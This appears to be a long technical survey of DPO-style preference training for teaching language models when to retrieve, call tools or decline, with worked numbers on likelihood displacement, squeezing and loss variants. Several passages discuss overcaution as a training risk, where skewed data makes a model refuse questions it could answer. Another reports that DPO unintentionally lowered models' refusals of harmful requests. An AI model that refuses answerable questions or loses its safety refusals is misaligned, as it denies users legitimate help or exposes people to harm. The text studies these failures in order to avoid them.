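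The preference stage raised nine of the ten exact-match scores and lowered the other, Llama's on PopQA, by 1.1 points. Except on CAG, the scores move in steps of 0.1 points, which suggests about 1,000 test questions per dataset and a standard error of around 1.5 points. The fall on PopQA and several of the smaller gains could therefore be due to chance. The gains of 5.6 points for Llama on HotpotQA and 8.4 for Qwen on 2WikiMultihopQA are less likely to be, but both are on datasets used in training.

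DeepRAG already had most of its advantage over other methods after imitation. Llama averaged 25.79 when prompted to reason without retrieval and 42.13 when given retrieved passages for every question. The best rival method that decides when to retrieve reached 40.68, less than always retrieving. Always retrieving also beat DeepRAG on CAG, by 55.45 to 52.96, probably because those questions are simple and need fresh information. The preprint's abstract reports an accuracy gain of 21.99%, and the 2026 conference version of *DeepRAG* reports 25.41%. Both figures are for the whole method, of which the preference pairs added two or three points.

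Training on the pairs also reduced searching. Llama's average number of retrievals per question fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on WebQuestions, but only from 1.13 to 1.09 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Nearly all of the WebQuestions reduction came on questions Llama got wrong, where the average fell from 0.56 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.12 on questions it answered correctly. Llama may have dropped searches that were finding nothing, or it may have started guessing where a search could have helped. Its accuracy on WebQuestions rose, which fits the first explanation better.

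A separate test on 2WikiMultihopQA checked whether the model retrieved when its internal knowledge was insufficient and refrained when it was sufficient. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two cases equal weight, rose from 0.709 to 0.743 in the preference stage. Always retrieving scores 0.5 on this measure but 0.718 on plain accuracy, because most of the questions needed retrieval. DeepRAG scores 0.749 on plain accuracy.

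### What happened when the pairs changed

Guan and colleagues also varied the data used for imitation. When they trained on the path with the most retrievals instead of the fewest, the average score over the five datasets fell from 44.60 to 41.12. With a random path, it fell to 40.56. The score on PopQA fell most, from 43.60 to 31.30 and 34.80 respectively. So the imitation examples had already taught the model something about when to retrieve before it saw any preference pairs.

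For the preference stage, they tried building pairs from every node of the tree instead of only the best path. They also tried sentence-level pairs ordered by retrieval efficiency.

| Llama-3-8B trained on | Average |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.60 |
| Imitation, then pairs from the best path | 46.59 |
| Imitation, then pairs from every node | 45.30 |
| Imitation, then sentence-level pairs | 21.14 |

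The preprint's ablation table gives 47.67 for the best path, but that row's entries for CAG, PopQA and WebQuestions appear to be F1 scores, although the columns are labelled exact match and the other rows use it. The figure of 46.59 comes from another comparison in the preprint, which uses exact match. This correction reduces the best path's lead over using every node from 2.4 points to 1.3.

Guan and colleagues explain that the sentence-level pairs taught incorrect preferences, so the model relied too much on internal knowledge and seldom searched. The CAG score fits this explanation, since it fell to 12.46, toward the 7.17 that prompting without retrieval gives. But on WebQuestions the model scored 12.90, about half the 25.20 that Llama gets when prompted to answer without searching. Relying on memory cannot account for that gap, so the training probably damaged the answers as well.

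### Pairs in both directions

In each of Zeng and colleagues' pairs, both solutions are correct and the preferred one makes fewer calls, so the preference reflects the number of calls rather than correctness. But the pairs include no case where a call was worth making, so calling less often everywhere also lowers the loss.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO does not raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the preference pairs. The proof is idealised. A real network uses the same weights for every response, so the probability of an absent response will drift during training, but no pair directly targets it. If no pair prefers a search to an unaided answer, the model's tendency to search therefore depends on the side effects of training on the other pairs.

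The reverse gap appears when every pair contrasts a success with a failure. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pair only if an automatic check passes one response's outcome and fails the other's. A response that succeeds with a needless tool call is therefore never ranked below one that succeeds without it. These pairs teach the model which decisions work, but they don't penalise tool calls themselves.

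In DeepRAG's pairs, the preferred option is retrieval where the best path needed it and memory where it didn't. The pairs also partly avoid the Tay Bridge problem, because the two options differ first in the choice of action, before the model has stated any fact.

Some retrieval work also aims to save tokens. *TeaRAG* (2025) describes a form of DPO that shortens the reasoning, with a reward that accounts for whether the model has gathered enough knowledge. Without such a condition, pairs that reward only brevity would favour guessing early, because that gives the shortest response.

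### One decision or a whole trajectory

*OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to a research agent's whole trajectories, which include everything the model does on a task, from its tool calls to its final answer. The fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and an evaluator scores the attempts. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four possible pairs, and a pair stays in the dataset only if the chosen attempt scored higher than the rejected one.

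Comparing whole trajectories is easy when the developer can grade only the result, but it doesn't show the model which steps were good or bad. DPO's log-ratio for a trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If an agent makes nine sensible calls and then a bad one, the rejected trajectory includes all ten, and the loss also penalises the sensible calls unless the chosen trajectory contains similar ones. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* describes a related problem in reinforcement learning for retrieval agents, where rewarding only the final outcome gives sparse and sometimes conflicting signals. It provides a dataset with feedback on individual steps.

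Yuan and colleagues isolate one decision at a time, using software environments that they can return to an earlier state:

1. A fine-tuned model works through a task, and the system saves the state at selected points.
2. At each of these points, the same model proposes alternative next moves.
3. The system restores the saved state before trying each move, then lets the model continue to the end, always taking its most probable next token.
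4. An automatic check decides whether each run completed the task.
5. If one move led to success and another to failure, the two moves become a pair. The later steps decide the label but stay out of the DPO loss.

They made 1,150 pairs this way and trained a 30-billion-parameter model that had already learned from 30,395 successful trajectories.

| Test of tool use | Base model | After imitation | After DPO |
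|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4 multi-turn | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, and the small set of pairs added 2.2 to 3.4 points. Within BFCL, the score rose from 47.0 to 55.0 on tasks with missing parameters, where the model needs details the user hasn't given. It fell from 63.0 to 61.5 on tasks with missing functions, where the model should notice that it lacks the right tool. Scores in these categories move in half-point steps, which suggests that each has 200 tasks and that the fall is about three tasks. That is too few to show that the pairs made the model call tools when none could help, but a developer worried about tool overuse would want to test this on a larger set.

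The comparison is between training with and without the pairs, so it does not show whether whole-trajectory pairs would have done worse. The labels can also be wrong. Each move gets only one continuation, so a good move followed by a blunder counts as a failure.

### On-policy and borrowed responses

Developers can sample both responses in a pair from the model they are training, or take them from another model, a human writer or a template. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) defines a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability, which is looser than requiring the model to have produced it. A short answer such as "144" would count as on-policy no matter who wrote it, while a long, formal refusal from a template might not.

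*P$^2$-DPO* argues that a model learns almost nothing from a chosen response far outside its range, because the implicit reward explodes and the gradient vanishes. This does not happen at the first step, when the model and its reference are identical and the log-ratio is zero, but it happens soon afterwards. Suppose a borrowed response has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, equivalent to thirty tokens at 10% each. If training raises this to 10⁻²⁰ and leaves the rejected response unchanged, the log-ratio is 23. At β = 0.1, the weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to 0.09. The pair then has little further effect on training, as if it were nearly learned, even though the model would still almost never write the chosen response.

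Fine-tuning the model on good examples first reduces this problem because it makes the desired responses more probable before DPO begins. DeepRAG and Davinci-Tool do this, then draw their preference pairs from the fine-tuned model.

Some direct evidence suggests that preference pairs work less well when they come from another model's responses. In the multilingual experiments in *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on pairs of its own responses. When trained on pairs from aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or got slightly worse. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the responses, not their quality. But aya-3B is a smaller model, so this comparison alone doesn't fully separate source from quality.

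Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy rejected responses into existing chat data. With good chosen responses, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the on-policy responses made up 10% of the data, and was 39.2 at 20%. With poor chosen responses, it rose only from 25.8 to 27.7 at 10%. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell even with good chosen responses, from 58.6 to 56.7 at 10% and 56.4 at 20%.

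They also considered training where the chosen responses stay fixed and the model generates new rejected responses as it learns. For a small β, they show that this is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their experiments supported this. The two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and their other scores were within a point of each other. A developer who uses one fixed refusal as the chosen response and the model's latest wrong answers as the rejected ones may therefore be doing something close to training the model to imitate the refusal.

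Developers can keep both answers in each pair current by working in rounds. In the on-policy experiments of *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the current model writes two answers to each prompt, a ranking model picks the better one, and each round uses its starting model as the new reference. To teach knowledge boundaries this way, developers would also need to relabel what the model knows in each round.

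Text the model didn't generate can also hurt performance in supervised fine-tuning. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the DeepRAG training data to reason over retrieved passages in the ordinary way, its average score fell from 42.13 to 33.93. They attribute the drop to training that forces the model to learn facts beyond its abilities, and DeepRAG's better result to examples the model generated itself.

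### The quality of each response and the gap between them

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen response matters more than the rejected one. They gave each prompt five responses of different quality, as scored by a reward model, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs of them. Before this training, the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 12.7%. On their larger dataset, when they kept the best response as chosen and varied the rejected one from worst to second best, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When they kept the worst response as rejected and improved the chosen one, it rose from 25.8% to 36.5%.

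A wide quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses often seems to help because the chosen responses in such pairs tend to be better. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and widened the gap by changing only the rejected ones, the win rate rose by just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

*AIR* (2025) finds that the absolute quality of the chosen response also matters. With the distribution of score gaps held the same, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points better overall than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. A pair scored 9 and 7 is therefore more useful than one scored 3 and 1. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares ways of choosing a pair from many samples. In most cases, it worked best to prefer a response about two standard deviations above the model's average reward over one about two below, which did better than pairing the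 best and worst responses. Pairs with very small gaps taught the model little.

This has led developers to filter their pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) finds that mislabelled and low-margin pairs are common in preference datasets, and that removing them improves results across several models. *Retrieval-Feedback-Driven Distillation and Preference Alignment for Efficient LLM-based Query Expansion* (2026) applies a similar rule to search. It compares two expanded versions of a query by how much each improves the search results, and discards the pair if the difference is below a threshold.

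Such a filter could remove the pairs that discourage tool overuse. In the four invented questions, answering 12 × 12 from memory scores only 0.1 higher than calling the calculator, while searching for the mayor scores 3.5 higher than guessing. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the mayor pair and discard the multiplication pair. Across a whole dataset, this would leave many pairs that favour calling tools and few that favour answering from memory. For pairs that teach whether a tool call is worth making, it makes more sense to filter by how certain the label is than by the difference in score.

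The finding that rejected responses matter little may not carry over either. In open-ended chat, a developer can keep the chosen response fixed and try many different rejected ones. When the model is choosing between searching and answering, the rejected response is the other action, so it determines what the model learns to avoid. A model trained to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer learns something different from one trained to prefer it to a correct answer.

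### The mix of questions and accidental shortcuts

The proportion of known to unknown questions also affects how often the model declines. Suppose the model cannot tell which questions in some group it knows, and 60% of the pairs for that group favour declining. As in the earlier 70% example, the best fit to the pairs multiplies the starting odds of declining by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 at β = 0.1 and 2.25 at β = 0.5. Real training usually stops well before this limit, but it moves the odds in that direction.

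A developer who collects mostly obscure questions, because models hallucinate on them, also trains the model to decline when it is unsure. If users mostly ask easier questions, the model may then refuse ones it could answer. Using equal numbers of obscure and easier questions would remove this bias, but would be appropriate only if the users' questions that the model is unsure about were also split about evenly between the two kinds.

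The two responses in a pair often differ in other ways too, and the model may learn those differences instead. Direct answers tend to be shorter than tool trajectories. If the shorter response is always preferred, the model can fit the preferences by favouring short responses, whether or not it knows the answer. If all the unknown questions concern recent events, the model can fit the preferences by topic alone, and may learn to decline any question about recent events, including those it could answer.

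A fixed refusal phrase has the same problem if it appears only in the chosen responses, because making the phrase more likely on every prompt lowers the loss. Cheng and colleagues counteract this by also using it as the rejected response on questions the model can answer. DeepRAG's two opening phrases can also each be chosen or rejected. If neither role dominates the dataset, making a phrase more likely helps only when the model relates it to the question.

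Another remedy is to make the responses as similar as possible. *DCRM* (2025) discusses earlier work in which a stronger model made small improvements to a rejected response. This removes many accidental differences, but it requires the stronger model and adds that model's text to the pairs. Davinci-Tool's restored states avoid both drawbacks because the same model writes both moves from the same context. The moves can still differ in length.

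### How many pairs

The studies use very different amounts of preference data.

| Study | Task | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Retrieve or answer from memory | 2,000 questions, with a pair for each subquery |
| Yuan and colleagues | Choose the next move in a tool task | 1,150 pairs |
| *OffSeeker* | Research with many steps | About 21,000 pairs of whole trajectories |
| Pan and colleagues | General chat | 4,603 or 41,633 prompts |

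One question can yield several preference pairs, so counts of questions and pairs are not interchangeable. Most questions in DeepRAG took three to five subqueries, so 2,000 questions could give roughly 6,000 to 10,000 pairs if the search succeeded on nearly all of them. *OffSeeker* made at most four pairs per task, so its 21,000 pairs came from at least 5,250 tasks.

Adding pairs without adding prompts may achieve little. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a small experiment on writing sonnets, scored by how closely the text matched a reference. DPO on 65 pairs, each from a different prompt, improved the score by 0.28 points over supervised fine-tuning. Expanding to 325 pairs by adding more rejected continuations for 65 prompts gave no improvement. This is weak evidence because the differences and the model were both small.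 But the result makes sense for teaching a model the limits of its knowledge, where a fifth wrong birthday for the same person helps much less than a question about someone else.

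## Choosing the loss and running the training

The choice of loss, learning rate and number of training steps affects accuracy because DPO can make a correct answer less likely even when that answer is the chosen response. An update's side effects can lower the probability of the chosen response by more than its direct effect raises it. The loss can still fall when this happens, because it measures only the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses.

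Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses start with a log-probability of −20.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap in log-ratios | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Later | −22 | −40 | 18 | 0.15 |

The chosen log-ratio is −2 and the rejected one is −20, so the gap is 18. Multiplying by β gives 1.8, and −log σ(1.8) is 0.15. The loss has fallen by more than three quarters, yet the chosen response is now about seven times less likely (e² ≈ 7.4). The loss would be the same if the chosen log-ratio were −18 and the rejected one −36.

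Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can be harmless, because the chosen response is only one wording of an answer, and the user won't notice if the lost probability goes to other wordings of it. It becomes a problem when the probability goes to a response with a different meaning.

### Where the lost probability goes

A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. When training lowers the probability of one token, it raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

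Suppose a model has four candidate names for the mayor of Tromsø, all wrong, and one large update pushes down the least likely.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name A | 60% | 79% |
| Name B | 25% | 16% |
| Name C | 10% | 5% |
| Name D (pushed down) | 5% | 0.3% |

Name A gained 19 points, of which at most 5 could have come from name D; most came from B and C. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and show that it is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely.

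In models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters trained on 5,000 chat preference pairs, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and every tracked paraphrase became less likely during direct preference optimisation (DPO). The total log-probability of the model's top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern for programming tasks, but the likelihood of the chosen responses held steady under supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

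For factual questions, squeezing helps if the model's most probable answer is correct. If the correct answer is only the second most probable, as it may be for a fact the model has partly learned, training can lower its probability even though no pair rejects it. If a developer prefers "I don't know" over a wrong name that the model would rarely produce, some of the probability may go to the wrong name it produces most often. It is safer to use the model's most common mistake as the rejected answer.

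The upward push on the chosen response offsets some of this. If both responses were single tokens and the network could set each token's score freely, the side effects on all other tokens would cancel exactly, and the chosen token's probability could only rise. But a real network computes each token's score by multiplying one shared internal vector with that token's own vector. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the internal vector along the difference between those two token vectors. Both words are negative, so their shared meaning largely cancels, and the remaining difference may point towards words with other meanings.

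A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how. The first coordinate stands for meaning, from negative to positive, and the second for tone. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, 1). If the token vectors stay fixed, moving the internal vector in that direction changes each token's score in proportion to the dot product of (0.5, 1) and the token's vector.

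| | Change in score per unit step | Start | After a step of size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | +0.5 | 85% | 53% |
| "Never" (rejected) | −0.75 | 5% | 0.3% |
| "Yes" | +1.5 | 10% | 46% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen twelvefold, as the loss demands, and the main beneficiary is "Yes".

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

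They then trained two chat models to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO made both models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Those refusals concern harm rather than ignorance, but training on knowledge boundaries can produce the same kind of pair. If the two correct solutions in one of Zeng and colleagues' pairs differ only in their tool calls, DPO could lower the probability of both and raise that of a wrong one. Razin and colleagues show that this displacement gets worse when one prompt's chosen response is another prompt's rejected response. That happens when "I don't know" is chosen for some questions and rejected for others, but a developer still needs both kinds of pair.

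To find risky pairs, Razin and colleagues propose a similarity score, CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. In tests on general chat data, chosen responses always lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, while the number of edits between the two texts was not a useful predictor. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, as pairs that reject a needless tool call usually do.

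Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusals fell again. This method discards at least 85% of the pairs, which wastes a lot of sampling when each pair took many samples to build.

### Changing the loss

The simplest change to the loss is an SFT term that rewards the chosen response directly. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

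$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the chosen response's length in tokens and α sets the strength of the extra term. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, pairing its own correct solutions with its own wrong ones. With α = 1, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%. Plain DPO on the same pairs reached 61.8%, and imitating the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2%. The chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the extra term. Imitation alone also raised the probability of the wrong solutions, which may be why it did worse than the combination.

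The extra term has a drawback when the chosen response is a fixed refusal, because it trains the model to imitate that phrase. It also does not rule out any outcome, as the worked example below shows. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term stopped refusals from falling but raised them less than filtering the pairs did.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts a penalty inside the loss that applies only when the chosen response drops below its starting probability:

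$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_w)\big)\Big)$$

With a large λ, the fall in the worked example no longer reduces the loss. But the penalty is zero once the chosen response is back to its starting probability. It therefore counters drops below that level without adding any pressure to make a correct answer more likely than it was at the start.

IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, addresses a different weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that when one response always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, without limit. The best fit gives the loser zero probability, whatever the value of β. This is the normal situation in knowledge-boundary training, where a threshold turns an estimated accuracy into a single verdict.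 IPO replaces the loss with a squared distance from a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

If the reference model is evenly split between two responses and β is 1, DPO trains the model to give the preferred response with 100% probability, and IPO with 62%. The IPO paper tested this on toy problems with three or four possible actions, not on language models.

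At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, so it would heavily penalise a gap of 18. But IPO constrains only the gap, so it would apply no penalty if the chosen response fell to −22 and the rejected one to −27, which are exactly 5 apart. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

The table applies these losses to the worked example. It assumes a chosen response of ten tokens, α = 1 and λ = 10.

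| Loss | Start | Chosen at −22, rejected at −40 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 2.69 | 2.35 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| IPO | 25 | 169 |

Three other variants from 2024 change more of the method. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) uses single responses marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. It compares each response's log-ratio with a baseline that measures how far the model has drifted overall. With a baseline of zero and β = 0.1, the good response's part of the loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.55 in the example, so the loss would at least penalise the fall in that response's probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO when one kind of label dominates the data, such as when a model gets most questions wrong. However, KTO never directly compares a refusal with a guess on the same question, and the developer wants to teach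 the model to choose between the two.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model, which saves memory, and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the loss as

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

where γ is a margin by which the chosen response should win. Averaging stops long responses from dominating, but it can reverse a comparison between a short answer and a long tool trajectory. If the chosen response has 4 tokens and a log-probability of −22, its average is −5.5. A rejected trajectory of 40 tokens at −40 has an average of −1, so SimPO would treat it as the likelier of the two. With no reference model, nothing in the loss holds the model near its starting point either.

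ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also has no reference model. It adds a preference term, based on the odds of the two responses, to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen responses, so SFT and preference training happen in one stage. The drawback for this use is that no fine-tuned model exists to sample from before preference training begins, so the first pairs have to come from an untuned model or elsewhere.

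*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO on GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs of each.

| Variant | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 |
| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. ORPO's apparent advantage and the difference between DPO-Positive and DPO were no longer significant. Five runs of one small model can easily miss a real gain of two or three points, and mathematics accuracy provides little evidence about when a model should decline. Still, the result gives developers no strong reason to expect a large improvement from switching variants. Pang and colleagues' 11-point gain from adding an SFT term is larger than any gain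 in this table, though it comes from a single, much larger model.

Another proposal keeps the loss unchanged. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to updates that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and uses an optimiser that avoids regions where the curvature is high.

### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

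Most developers fine-tune the model on good examples before the preference stage. This makes the desired responses more probable and teaches the model the format of a tool call or a refusal, so it doesn't have to learn that format from comparisons during DPO. The fine-tuned model then becomes the reference model.

After SFT, DPO mostly makes the model more reliable at things it can already do. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares the two stages on logic problems with checkable answers. The SFT and DPO versions of a 4-billion-parameter model both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version solved only 25 problems that the SFT version never did, and the SFT version solved 8 that the DPO version never did, but the DPO version succeeded more consistently across repeated attempts. By analogy, training on preference pairs should help a model state a half-known fact more reliably,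 but is unlikely to teach it one it never learned.

A long warm-up has its own risks. Ren and Sutherland found that the probability of the chosen responses fell further during DPO when the SFT stage had lasted longer. One explanation, which *MaPPO* (2025) recounts, is that a model fine-tuned thoroughly on the chosen responses already produces them at about the right rate, so any change to its distribution lowers their log-probability on average. Ren and Sutherland also found that training on the answer to one question raised its probability as a response to other questions. If the warm-up data contain the same refusal hundreds of times, the model will probably give it more often, whatever the question.

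Ren and Sutherland suggest fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely when DPO begins, which weakens the squeezing effect. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's responses beat those of the ordinary method in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. Rejected responses in chat are often still decent, but in knowledge-boundary training a rejected response may be an invented fact, such as a birthday, which the initial fine-tuning would teach the model to state.

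Some developers keep the SFT term throughout training. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) train agents to prefer an expert's next action over the model's most probable wrong one. They add an SFT term with a weight of 0.5 to a DPO loss with β = 0.008. In an idealised analysis, they show that both terms initially push in the same direction, with strengths of 0.5 and β/2, so the SFT term starts out 125 times as strong. With a 9-billion-parameter model, success on customer-service tasks rose from 21.7% after plain SFT to 41.4% with their method. The method also rewrites each example in several formats, so the preference term may explain only part of the gain.

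### Limiting drift

β, the learning rate and the number of steps together determine how far the model moves from its reference. β works partly by controlling when a pair stops mattering. For a pair's weight in the update to fall from 0.5 to 0.05, the gap in log-ratios has to reach 5.9 at β = 0.5, 29 at β = 0.1, and 368 at Chen and Yuille's β = 0.008. Each push is also proportional to β, so a small β gives gentler pushes that continue for much longer.

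Since β sets no hard limit when one response always wins, developers also have to restrain training through the learning rate and the stopping point. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard safeguard. Pang and colleagues tried four values of β between 0.05 and 1 and settled on 0.1, with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷. They trained for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about one and a half passes through the data, then kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems. Ren and Sutherland's most dramatic curves come from eight passes, so a short run may never reach that point. For knowledge boundaries, the held-out questions should include ones the model could answer before training, so that the developer can see how many correct answers are lost to new refusals.

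### Repeated rounds

A fixed set of preference pairs gets less useful as training proceeds. The model stops making the mistakes in those pairs, so the rejected responses become unlikely, and pushing down unlikely responses causes the most squeezing. The labels also go out of date as the knowledge boundary moves. Sampling new responses from the model and labelling them fixes both problems.

Pang and colleagues ran their method for four rounds, each time drawing 30 new solutions per problem and using the latest model as the reference. Accuracy was 73.1% after the first round, then rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy only to 74.8%, so the second round's gain came mainly from updating the model and its samples. From the third round, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to still collect enough wrong solutions.

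Resetting the reference in every round also resets the limit on drift, so a model can drift far over several rounds even if it moves only a little in each. Chen and Yuille instead sample new wrong actions from the current model but keep the original reference. Later rounds also carry another risk, because as the model improves, more of its sampled pairs will contain two responses of the same kind, such as two correct answers or two refusals, and pairs of similar responses are most prone to displacement.

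### Tool-Light

*Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) applies repeated rounds of preference training to tool use. Its method, Tool-Light, trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search engine and a Python interpreter. Training begins with SFT on existing tool-use examples. The preference stages use only the questions that the original model got wrong without tools.

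For each question, the fine-tuned model writes several complete solutions. It also writes one main solution and then branches from the points where it was most uncertain about the next tokens, which is cheaper than starting afresh each time. Two DPO stages follow, with different rules for choosing pairs:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | The correct solution with the fewest calls and least uncertainty | A wrong solution with more calls |
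| Second stage, easy questions | A correct solution with fewer calls and low uncertainty | The wrong solution with the most calls |
| Second stage, hard questions | The correct solution with the longest reasoning | The wrong solution with the shortest reasoning |

For complete solutions, the first stage prefers the shortest correct one to a longer wrong one, so the whole stage favours brevity. The second stage corrects for that. The newly trained model attempts the questions again. A question counts as easy if the model now gets it right at least half the time, and as hard if its correct solutions number less than half its wrong ones. On hard questions, the model learns to prefer longer reasoning. Training on these pairs gives a new model, which samples again for the next loop.

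| Stage | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model prompted to use tools | 35.3 |
| After SFT | 56.6 |
| After the first DPO stage | 57.4 |
| After one loop of the second stage | 57.9 |
| After two loops | 58.0 |
| After three loops | 56.1 |
| After four loops | 56.4 |
| After five loops | 54.1 |

SFT accounted for 21.3 of the 22.7 points gained, and the DPO stages added the other 1.4. The difference between one loop and two is negligible. Two of the benchmarks are mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, and from the first loop to the second the model gained one problem in one competition and lost one in the other. By the fifth loop the model was worse than before any preference training. Chen and colleagues suggest that useful pairs had become scarce and that the model was overfitting. The choice of pairs mattered more than the number of loops. Picking the chosen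 solutions at random gave a score of 53.6, and picking the rejected ones at random gave 53.9, both below SFT alone.

The evidence on tool calls is less direct, because the Tool-Light paper does not report the number of calls after each stage. It reports efficiency, which is the score on each question divided by the number of calls, averaged over questions. Efficiency was 0.42 after one loop, 0.44 after two and 0.36 after five. This measure combines accuracy with the number of calls, and it is undefined for a question answered without any calls. The paper also reports that Tool-Light was more efficient and wrote shorter responses than Tool-Star, an earlier system. All ten of Tool-Star's listed scores are identical to those of Tool-Light after SFT, so this may be a comparison of the same model before and after DPO. If so, the preference stages made tool use more efficient.

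That would still not show that the model learned the limits of its internal knowledge. The preference data contained only questions that the original model had failed without tools, so the model mainly learned how many tool calls to make when it needed any.

### Warning signs during training

Neither the loss nor the accuracy of ranking held-out pairs reliably shows how well training is going. In the 20-variant comparison, one variant's loss rose to 84, but the model still averaged 52.6%, above plain DPO. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, tested two versions of a DPO method that requires a wider gap for stronger preferences. The version that ranked held-out pairs more accurately wrote worse responses.

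A falling chosen log-probability is more informative, if the developer records it separately from the rejected one. A small fall early on is common. If it continues, the next step is to sample answers and see what has replaced the chosen response. On questions the model knew before training, a different wording of the right answer is fine, but a different answer means DPO is damaging the model's internal knowledge.

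Response length can change suddenly because DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in a response. Making each token in a rejected 400-token tool trajectory 5% less likely lowers the total by about 20, as much as the whole fall in the worked example. For a four-token refusal to fall by the same amount, each token would have to become about 150 times less likely. The model can therefore reduce the loss easily by making long rejected responses less likely, and it may start avoiding long responses in general, including the tool calls it needs. A sudden increase in length can mean that the model has begun to repeat itself, which Ren and Sutherland link to the squeezing effect.

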